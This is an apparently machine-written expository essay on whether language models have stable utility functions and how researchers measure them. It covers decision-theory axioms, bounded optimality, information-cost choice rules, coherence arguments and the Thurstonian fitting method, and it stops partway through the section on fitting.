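# Stable utility functions in language models with limited computation, and how they are measured

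## Preferences, utility functions and language models

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how people choose, and researchers have recently begun to fit them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the basic method, researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then look for a set of numbers that accounts for its answers.

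Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. They found that a utility function accounted for the models' answers, and more accurately for larger models. They calculated from the utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They concluded that value systems have emerged in AI. Most of these researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, whose newsletter issue *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* contrasts the finding with the common view that language models are passive tools with no goals or values of their own.

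Other researchers dispute how much utility functions describe beyond a model's answers. A utility function can summarise a set of answers without describing anything that persists between conversations or affects what the model does when it writes code or carries out a task for a user.

### Preferences and coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or choice-worthy. Formal treatments start from a single relation, weak preference, which holds when an agent ranks one option at least as high as another. An agent strictly prefers A to B if it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, and is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other.

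Completeness requires that the chooser rank or tie every pair of options. Transitivity requires that if B ranks at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then C ranks at least as high as A, which rules out cycles. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences that satisfy both conditions coherent. Either condition can fail for understandable reasons. A person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Someone who compares cars by speed in one pairing, by safety in the next and by beauty in the last may go round in a circle, although each comparison made sense when taken alone. (The classic argument against such circles is the money pump, in which a trader with cyclic preferences pays to end up where she began.)

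For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. A system can meet both conditions without valuing anything. For example, a computer program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet makes complete and transitive choices, so a utility function fits them perfectly. Forced choice, a question format that lets the model answer only with one of two options, guarantees completeness because the model must rank every pair. Mazeika and colleagues therefore assess completeness indirectly, by how decisively a model picks and whether it picks the same way under different framings.

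### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The utility functions described so far are ordinal, meaning that their numbers represent only the order of the options. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. A cardinal utility function also represents how far apart the options are in her preferences. The usual way to measure this is to offer her a lottery, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

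Suppose we assign the traveller a utility of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff, and she finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The ticket's expected utility is the sum of the prizes' utilities, each weighted by its probability: 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Bangkok therefore has a utility of 3/4. We can now predict that she should give up Bangkok for a ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff, which has an expected utility of 0.8, but not for one with a 70% chance. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities of 1, 4 and 5, and the 80% ticket has an expected utility of 4.2, which is still higher than Bangkok's. Because the scale is arbitrary, we can't compare the size of two people's utilities, or two language models', without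 further assumptions.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the rule of ranking lotteries by expected utility from four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, so no outcome is so bad that the chooser would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in return for something better. Independence requires that when two lotteries give the same chance of the same prize, that shared part does not affect which lottery is better. A chooser who satisfies all four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem establishes that this function exists, but not that the chooser computes it or wants to maximise it.

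One well-known violation of the independence axiom is the paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates it with a hundred lottery tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a draw with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. If the prize on those 66 tickets is changed to nothing in both options, many people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400. No utilities fit both choices, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires the reverse. Preferences over sure outcomes can therefore be coherent even when choices between lotteries fail the stricter test of expected utility.

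### Stated, revealed, stable and emergent preferences

Stated preferences are what a chooser says it prefers, and revealed preferences are what its actions imply. The two are hard to distinguish in a language model, since everything it does is produce text. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly measuring stated preferences. The model reads two descriptions and names one, and its choice has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count a choice as revealed only if the model must then do the task it picked. In their trials, a model writes its choice on the first line of its reply and then starts the task.

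The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces a long disagreement in economics and philosophy over whether preferences cause choices or merely describe patterns in them. Behaviourists identify preferences with patterns of choice. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, so a machine without such states can at most behave as if it had preferences. Functionalists take a middle position, treating preferences as real to the extent that the best theories of behaviour need them. Wang and colleagues take a preference to be a disposition to choose one thing over another, which avoids the question of consciousness and suits most experiments on language models.

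Preferences are stable if they stay the same when the wording, context, task or other available options change in ways that should not matter. In the simplest failures, a model's choice flips when the labels change from a and b to x and y, or when the two options swap places. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes such a model as responding to surface form. The program that ranks outcomes alphabetically would also fail, because renaming an outcome moves it in the ranking. Whether a change should matter is sometimes less clear. A polite dinner guest may decline an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, but take it when there is also an orange. The orange changes her choice between the apple and nothing, but arguably it also changes the option, because she is no longer taking the last piece of fruit. Likewise, a model that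 chooses differently as a medical assistant and as a game character may have unstable preferences, or it may be answering a different question in each role.

Emergent preferences are those that arise from training without developers specifying them. Mazeika and colleagues also use "emergent" to describe coherence that appears as models grow, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for preferences that training objectives do not easily explain. A tendency to pick the shorter version of a tedious task might count as emergent, since training often rewards models for doing tedious work, but an aversion to questions that carry a risk of harm would not, because developers train for it. Such judgements are provisional because outsiders rarely know everything that went into a model's training.

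### How a language model arrives at a choice

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of numerical parameters, that takes in a text and gives a score to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. This is sampling, and because of it the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much they vary. If the model gives "A" a score of 2 and "B" a score of 1, and these are the only candidates, the probability of "A" is

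e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T)),

which comes to 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5, and approaches certainty as T nears zero. One answer therefore reveals little, and experimenters often repeat their questions.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must state its choice in a single token, the selection rule is exactly Daniel McFadden's conditional logit, a random utility model (one in which each option's utility varies from choice to choice), and the token scores can serve as an index of utility. This gives researchers a way to measure utility, but it isn't evidence that the model has values, because the equivalence holds for any question. The scores are also attached to the labels "A" and "B", so they include any bias toward one letter.

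Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues a document as a plausible author would, so when asked for a preference it may give that of any such author. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding responses that human raters or automatic checks favour. Chatbots use the resulting instruction-tuned models.

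Even then, a model can play many roles. Companies that deploy one usually begin the conversation with a system prompt, which sets out the model's job, its rules and often a persona, or character, for it to adopt. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model from Meta, simulate the preferences of American politicians, and computed utilities for the simulated politicians as they had for the models. One network with one set of parameters can thus yield many utility functions. Speaking of *the* utility function of a model assumes that one of them, presumably the assistant's, persists across the roles that users and companies assign.

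Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so that later tokens can build on earlier ones. Single-token experiments exclude this, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* leaves open whether the preferences it measures would persist if the models reasoned first. A model becomes an agent, in the engineering sense, when software repeatedly carries out what it writes as actions and feeds back the results. Wang and colleagues gave models "free time" of up to ten turns in an isolated computing environment with a command line and web search. In such a setting, a model's preferences can affect the world as well as its choice of answer letter.

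### What bounded compute means

The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern place conditions on a finished ranking but don't cover the computation needed to produce one. Bounded compute is a limit on the computation available for a choice. A standard language model passes text through a fixed number of layers for each token, however hard the question is, so a choice between two public health programmes gets roughly as much computation per token as a greeting. The model can do more computation only by writing more, and this is also limited, because developers and users cap the length of its reasoning and every model has a maximum length of text it can take in. These limits matter most in planning, because an agent with ten possible actions at each of ten steps faces ten billion sequences and can work through the consequences of very few.

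Memory is also limited. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* make 124,750 possible pairs. If each pair is presented in a fresh conversation, the model has no record of its earlier answers, so any ordering of the outcomes has to come from its parameters and the prompt. The network may compute something like a value for each outcome and compare the two, or it may have learned from its training text which outcome people usually consider better and reproduce that opinion case by case. The choices alone do not show which explanation is correct.

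### Four claims

The statement that a language model has a utility function runs together four claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the model's choices fit a utility function, meaning that some assignment of numbers accounts for its answers and also predicts answers that weren't used in the fitting. The alphabetical program passes this test.

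A model could be coherent within every context and still have a different utility function in each, so stability across contexts needs its own test. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests it by fitting utilities separately in five deployment contexts, with the outcome "no change" fixed at zero in each so that the scales share a reference point. An earlier experiment in the same paper found that context shifts how models rank countries.

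Another claim is that the utility function guides behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked their models open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. This still tests only what the models say. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) instead tests how well a model does ordinary work, such as translating a passage or writing up an incident, when the prompt describes what success would bring about, for instance funding for a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital. If fitted utilities drove behaviour, the model should do better work for outcomes it ranks highly. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as no reliable effect.

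The remaining claim is that the model represents utilities internally and does not merely choose as if it did. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to the network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility from the activity its description produces. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to choices. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose. Testing that would require altering the representation and checking whether the choices change.

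## What theory says about utility functions under limited computation

In classical decision theory, a rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call this perfect rationality and argue that no agent can achieve it outside trivial settings. Working out the best action takes time, and the situation changes while the agent is calculating.

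The calculation becomes much harder when the agent can observe only part of its situation. If a robot's sensors always give its exact location, it needs one best action for each place and each number of steps remaining, and it can find these by working backwards from the last step. If it has only an unreliable sensor, its best action may depend on every reading so far. With two possible actions, two possible readings and ten steps, the robot needs an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible sequences of readings. That allows 2^1023 possible plans, a number with 308 digits. Good algorithms can skip most of these plans for some problems, but complexity theorists have proved that the general problem is intractable on standard assumptions. A language model that advises a user or repairs a program faces a similar problem, since it never observes the user's intentions directly and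 rarely observes the whole state of the computer.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying how people and firms decide when they have limited time and ability to deliberate. As Russell and Subramanian recount, he focused on satisficing, which means deliberating only until some option meets a preset standard. Suppose a tenant takes the first flat that she rates at least 6 out of 10. If she sees flats that she rates 5, 7 and 9, in that order, she takes the 7. In the reverse order, she takes the 9. Her ratings are the same, but an observer who saw only her choices would conclude that her preferences were unstable. A satisficer choosing between two acceptable options always takes whichever comes first, which is one of the failures that experimenters look for in language models.

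### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian consider several ways to relax perfect rationality. An agent could eventually return the choice that would have been best when it started thinking, but a chess program built this way might take 10^50 times too long to move. An agent could also choose optimally which calculations to do, but making that choice is itself a calculation, and often a harder one than the original problem.

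Their own proposal, bounded optimality, assesses whole programs instead of individual actions. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that results when machine M runs program l in a set of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

Perfect rationality maximises over every possible rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program could follow in time. Bounded optimality excludes those rules. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing chess under tournament rules. A program that searched every line of play to the end would choose excellent moves if it could finish, but it would run out of time. The memory holds about 67 million bits, so it can store any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs. At least one of these must have the best expected tournament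 score, though nobody knows which.

The utility function in this definition is the designer's. Russell and Subramanian write that some agents may represent it explicitly, "but this is by no means required". They illustrate the theory with a machine that must read the address on each letter and route it before the next letter arrives. Its programs consist of decision rules, each with a running time and an expected quality. Suppose three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best program is the 5-second rule alone if the deadline is always 6 seconds, and the 7-second rule alone if it is always 8 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, the 7-second rule finishes in time only 30% of the time, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running all three rules from fastest to slowest has an expected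 value of 0.25.

With a known deadline, then, the best program contains one rule and never compares the value of two outcomes. Only the designer's calculation uses utilities. Training a neural network resembles this kind of design because it searches for parameters that score well on some measure. The best-scoring parameters may produce good answers by recognising familiar cases, without representing a utility function. The network's answers may also be quite inconsistent, because a program that does well on average gains little or nothing from answering consistently when questions rarely arise or don't affect its score. Many of the questions researchers ask language models about hypothetical outcomes are probably of this kind.

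Limits on computation also come in different forms. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, compares two chess players with the same goal. One looks up each position in a stored table of past positions and successful moves, and the other uses a fixed chess engine that searches ahead. Extra thinking time improves only the engine's moves, and extra memory and experience improve only the table's. A language model resembles the table when it answers in a single token, but it has some of the engine's abilities when it writes out its reasoning first. A larger network and a longer chain of reasoning may therefore change its choices in different ways.

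### A price on departing from a default

Bounded optimality defines the best program but doesn't provide a general formula for what that program will choose. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive such a formula by treating a decision as a change from default behaviour. Before thinking, the agent would take each action a with probability p0(a). Thinking about the utilities changes these probabilities to p(a), and this change takes computation.

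Ortega and Braun make three assumptions about the resources needed to narrow down a set of possibilities. The amount depends only on the probability of what remains, it is larger for less probable results, and the amounts for successive steps add up. Only a logarithm satisfies all three, so reaching a result of probability p requires −(1/β) log p in resources. For example, picking out one of eight equally likely options takes three halvings, and so requires three times the resources of picking out one of two. They motivate this with a physical analogy, in which a piston pushes a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box and does work proportional to −log p. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) uses the same reasoning, starting from the observation that any real decision-maker is a physical system.

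The average cost of moving from p0 to p is then 1/β times a quantity called the divergence of p from p0, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. The agent maximises its expected utility minus this cost:

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p0(a)).

The parameter β is the agent's decision precision, which measures how reliably it picks the option with the higher utility. When β is large, the penalty for departing from the default is small.

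To find the best p, define a candidate

p\*(a) = p0(a)·exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(a)·exp(βU(a)).

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the definition gives U(a) = (1/β) log(Z·p\*(a)/p0(a)). If we substitute this into the agent's objective, the terms in p0 cancel and leave

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p\*(a)).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when p and p\* are identical. The best choice probabilities are therefore p\*, and the agent chooses each action a with probability proportional to p0(a)·exp(βU(a)).

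Suppose there are three options with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the default is to choose each a third of the time. At β = 1, the options have weights of e² = 7.39, e = 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table also shows the probabilities at β = 3, and with a default that strongly favours the middle option.

| Default probabilities | β | Utility 2 | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
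|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.002 |

With the uniform default and β = 1, an agent that always picked the best option would have a utility of 2 but pay log 3, or about 1.10, for the computation. That leaves 0.90, which is less than the 1 it would average by choosing at random for free. The probabilities in the first row give it 1.31 after costs. Under this theory, an agent that sometimes picks a worse option may therefore be doing as well as it can. As β grows without limit, the agent always picks the best option, and as β falls to zero it simply follows its default. (A negative β describes an agent that favours the worst option.)

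In the last two rows, the agent's most likely choice changes from the middle option to the best one, although its utilities are the same throughout. An experimenter who gave such an agent more time to think might conclude that its preferences had changed, when its habits had lost some of their influence.

A language model's single-token choices fit this formula automatically, because of how the model converts token scores into probabilities, and not because it pays a price for departing from a default. The theory applies more directly to training. When developers fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, they often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training then aims to maximise the expected reward minus λ times the divergence from the starting model, where λ sets the size of the penalty. This is the same objective with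 the reward r in place of U and 1/λ in place of β. A perfectly optimised model would therefore give each answer y with probability proportional to p_start(y)·exp(r(y)/λ). Real training only approximates this, but the formula helps us to interpret fitted utilities. In the ideal case, the log-probability of an answer is

log p_start(y) + r(y)/λ − log Z,

so a utility function fitted to the model's answers combines what the starting model already found likely with what the developers rewarded. If a model prefers one outcome to another, the preference may come from either source. Emergent preferences could come from the starting model or from the way the reward extends to questions that developers never considered.

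### What the choices leave undetermined

For any two options a and b, the rule gives

p(a)/p(b) = (p0(a)/p0(b)) · exp(β(U(a) − U(b))).

Choices therefore reveal only the product of β and the utility differences. An agent with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 3 has the same choice probabilities as one with utilities of 6, 3 and 0 and β = 1. If one language model answers more decisively than another, its utilities may differ more between the outcomes, or it may respond more reliably to a small difference. Both can produce the same choice probabilities, so researchers have to fix the utility scale by convention.

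An unknown default also makes utilities harder to infer. An agent that values all three options equally but has default probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 behaves like the agent in the first row of the table. Experimenters can remove some defaults, such as a habit of answering "A", by swapping the options, because a preference follows the outcome to its new letter. Swapping doesn't help when the default is attached to the outcome itself, for instance because its description uses a phrase that is common in the training text. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Mindermann and Armstrong, addresses the more general problem of inferring what an agent wants without knowing how rational it is.

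Limited computation can make an agent appear to have a preference it lacks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect. If players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, defecting throughout is the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone). Russell and Subramanian describe a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. As long as that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the game has an equilibrium that is essentially cooperative. An observer who assumed that these machines had unlimited computation might infer that they care about each other's payoffs, although they are as selfish as the unlimited players and differ only in having less memory.

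### Whether computational limits show up in finite data

In consumer theory, a shopper buys the bundle of goods with the highest utility among those she can afford. This bundle can be extremely hard to compute. If goods come only in whole units, she may have to compare an enormous number of combinations. It seems natural to object that real shoppers can't do this, and that their purchases should show evidence of their limits.

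In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) prove that if a set of purchases is consistent with a consumer who maximises some utility function, it is also consistent with one whose utility function can be maximised in strongly polynomial time. Roughly, this means that the number of steps grows at a manageable rate with the number of goods and doesn't depend on how large the prices are. Requiring the utility function to be easy to maximise therefore rules out no data that the ordinary theory allows. They conclude that computational constraints have "no empirical consequences whatsoever" for consumer choice theory. In the 2011 version, they explain that the theory only requires consumers to behave rationally, which can be easier than solving the optimisation problem that defines rational behaviour.

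The result is less surprising given how little a finite record of choices establishes. A year of receipts gives some information about how a shopper ranks the bundles she bought against others she could have afforded, but it leaves the rest of her utility function open, so a theorist can complete it in a convenient way. A simpler version of this argument applies to language models. If a model gives perfectly consistent answers about 500 outcomes, a ranked list of those outcomes reproduces every answer. Reading from the list takes almost no computation, even if the outcomes are wars and epidemics whose consequences nobody could fully work out. A good fit therefore isn't evidence that the model weighed those consequences.

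The theorem weakens one argument against fitted utilities. Even if maximising a fitted utility function exactly would be too hard for a language model, an easier function may account for the same answers, so the difficulty alone isn't a reason to dismiss the fit. The theorem is at most an analogy for language models, because it concerns exact choices under a budget and they answer questions with some randomness. It also doesn't imply that agents with limited computation will be consistent. A tired shopper may well buy bundles that fit no utility function, and the theorem doesn't predict how often this happens.

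### The argument that pressure makes agents coherent

The usual reason to expect that a utility function can summarise a system's choices is that incoherent agents waste resources. They therefore have a reason to become coherent, and anyone training or designing them has a reason to make them so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, sets out this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

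He imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. The waiter offers pineapple instead for one penny. The diner prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he pays.
2. The waiter offers to replace the pineapple with onion for free. The diner prefers onion, so he accepts.
3. The waiter offers to replace the onion with mushroom for free. The diner prefers mushroom, so he accepts again.

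The diner now has the slice he started with and one penny less. He has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy was better in some respect he cares about and worse in none. Here, the better strategy was to keep his original slice and his penny. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have prevented the loss, whichever topping he liked best.

Yudkowsky extends the argument from rankings to quantities with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a budget of $100 million. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more lives by moving the money. Setting aside options too large for his remaining budget, he can avoid all such mistakes only if his decisions are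 consistent with a single price for a life. This is true even if he finds it offensive to put a price on a life and never thinks of one.

This is a reason to take implied exchange rates seriously when an agent is allocating a budget towards a goal. The price follows from the assumption that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, and the argument gives no independent reason to believe this. But researchers calculate how many lives in one country a language model would trade for a life in another from its answers to separate questions. The model has no budget to allocate, and it loses nothing if its answers are inconsistent.

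Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. He adds that if an AI were much more intelligent than us, we might not be able to detect its remaining inconsistencies, so it could make sense to treat it as coherent. This argument doesn't apply to a system whose inconsistencies we can find by swapping the order of two options.

The money pump argument also depends on someone being there to exploit circular preferences. A language model can express such preferences across three separate conversations without losing any money. Training will discourage them only if they lower the model's score. Rewarding a model for completing long tasks creates pressure towards consistency in the choices those tasks involve, because a model that repeatedly undoes its own work will do badly. If developers reward single answers instead, a rater may never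 see two answers that conflict. Training may therefore make a model coherent about how to fix a program long before it makes the model coherent about the value of a museum or a species, and only measurement can establish how coherent it is in either area.

### The objection that any behaviour maximises something

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah argues that knowing an agent maximises expected utility doesn't tell us what it will do. For any agent, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the agent would take action a after a history h of observations and actions, and 0 if it wouldn't. The agent receives 1 at every step and any other policy receives less, so the agent maximises U. This construction works for any behaviour, including that of a chess champion or a machine that prints the same word forever.

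It also works for the diner. We can assign a utility of 1 to paying a penny for pineapple when he is about to receive mushroom, and do the same for each of his other swaps. The three trades then give him what he wants. They seemed wasteful only because we assumed that he cared about pizza and money and not about the sequence of trades. Shah also points out that most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries. If the world is deterministic and we observe one history, we learn only that the agent chose it over the others, and some transitive ranking will always put it first. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

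Coherence can therefore be tested only after someone decides what counts as an outcome and which differences between situations are irrelevant. Researchers do this when they fix a list of outcomes and treat wording and order as irrelevant. If a model then gives cyclic answers, we could still call it coherent by saying that it values each outcome differently depending on the question, but this would defeat the purpose of the test.

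In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but thinks it misses that a system will look goal-directed when it is worthwhile to model it as maximising utility. One way to judge whether such a model is worthwhile is to ask whether the utility function is shorter than a record of the agent's behaviour, and whether it can predict behaviour outside that record. Shah's function needs a separate entry for every history, so it is no shorter than the full record and can't predict anything beyond it. A list of 500 utilities that accounts for most of 124,750 pairwise choices is far shorter than a list of those choices, and we can fit it to some of them and test it on the rest.

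This is a good answer to the objection that fitted utilities are empty. It is less convincing as evidence of goals, because a program that ranks outcomes alphabetically passes the same test with an even shorter description. To attribute a goal to a system, we would also want to see it reach the same end by different means when circumstances change.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also replies to Shah. She describes goal-directed agents as those that consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence arguments still imply a force toward such behaviour. Shah's construction doesn't refute this, since a force can exist even if logic permits every kind of behaviour. But the force may be weak, and other forces may oppose it. For instance, training that rewards a model for playing whatever role a user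 assigns may favour different preferences in each role over a single set that persists across roles.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a different step in the argument. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that none of the theorems they cite proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bettor with inconsistent probabilities can be made to lose money, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

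Thornley thinks that an advanced agent might not have complete preferences. He distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. If you are indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make you prefer it to the album, you have a preferential gap between them.

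Let A be the egg, A− the same egg with a small chip, and B the album. You prefer A to A−, but you have a gap between A and B and between A− and B. No utility function can represent these preferences. If neither of two options is better, a utility function has to give them the same number, so A and A− would both have the same utility as B. They would then have the same utility as each other, which contradicts your preference for A.

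Thornley considers a money pump, suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang, that might exploit you even if you know about every offer in advance. At the first step, you can take A, the undamaged egg, or go on. If you go on, you can take B or A−, the chipped egg. You don't prefer A to B, so you might go on. You don't prefer B to A−, so you might then take A−. You would end up with the chipped egg when you could have had the undamaged one.

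However, your preferences don't require this. The diner preferred every swap he accepted, but you could take B at the second step without acting against any preference. Thornley proposes never choosing an option that you consider worse than one you have already turned down. After you turn down A, this policy excludes the dominated option, A−, so you take B, which isn't worse than A.

Thornley also argues that the policy never requires you to act against your preferences. He assumes that your strict preferences are transitive, that you know which offers are coming, and that you can predict your own later choices. You would then turn down A only if at least one later option was no worse than A. Suppose the policy excluded X because it was worse than A, and left you with Y, which you considered worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than A. Every later option would then be worse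 than A, so you wouldn't have turned A down.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson used money-pump arguments to defend all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in a 2022 book. Thornley notes that Gustafsson presents the axioms as requirements of rationality, not as predictions about AI systems, and that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Those arguments therefore don't apply to an agent that can reasonably have incomplete preferences.

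In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Rohin Shah replies with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a definite price, which may be negative, for moving from any situation to any other, and never pays money overall for a series of moves that returns it to where it started. If it would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand money to move from C back to A. Thornley agrees that this is a theorem, but answers that it only rules out cycles. Shah accepts that it assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. He adds that the case for AI risk can't rest on coherence theorems alone, since it also needs a reason to expect AI systems to have goals. Another commenter is less persuaded by the post, and thinks that critics need a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of reaching the same conclusion.

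Thornley seems to be right that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without a utility function. It is less clear how much his alternative helps an agent with limited computation. To follow his policy, an agent has to remember which options it has turned down. It also has to know which options are coming and predict its own choices to be sure that the policy will never conflict with its preferences. Thornley says that if an agent lacks this knowledge or ability, its losses don't necessarily mean that its preferences are defective. Real systems often do lack it. For example, a language model with no record of earlier conversations can't know what it turned down in them.

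Incomplete preferences would also be easy to misread in an experiment. An agent that follows Thornley's policy might choose either B or A− when first offered the two, but it would always choose B if it had already turned down A. A test of stability would record this dependence on earlier choices as a failure, even though the agent's preferences hadn't changed. Forcing the agent to choose between A and B would hide the fact that it lacks a preference between them.

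Researchers could look for gaps by improving one option slightly and checking whether the agent's choices shift, but the effect of a small improvement is hard to detect. If the agent is indifferent and the improvement raises βU by 0.1, then under the choice rule it will pick the improved option 52.5% of the time instead of 50%. Estimating that percentage to within 2.5 points with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 independent answers. Researchers don't need these samples if they can read the probabilities directly from the model.

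## How a utility function is fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or spending an hour on an essay about Hume. Others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The list also includes sums of money, among them $10 and $500,000.

Each question presents two of these outcomes, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world. The researchers ask the model which implied state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they ask ten times at a temperature of 1, then swap the outcomes and ask ten more times. This gives 20 answers for each pair of outcomes x and y, and the share that favours x is their estimate of how often the model prefers x to y.

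Twenty answers are too few to measure a preference precisely. If a model chose between two outcomes by tossing a fair coin, its score for either one would fall between 30% and 70% about 96% of the time. The method therefore relies on combining information from many pairs.

### The Thurstonian model

Mazeika and colleagues combine the answers with a Thurstonian model, a random utility model named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. Each time the language model compares x with y, the utility of x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx², and the utility of y is a draw from a distribution with its own mean and variance. The outcome with the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability that this difference is above zero is

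P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the utilities of x and y have means of 1.0 and 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1, so the probability that the model chooses x is Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. We would expect it to choose x in 14 or 15 of the 20 answers. If each variance were 2 instead, the same difference in means would give a probability of Φ(0.3), or about 0.62.

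Software searches for the 500 means and 500 variances that best fit the answers. As with the traveller's utilities, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

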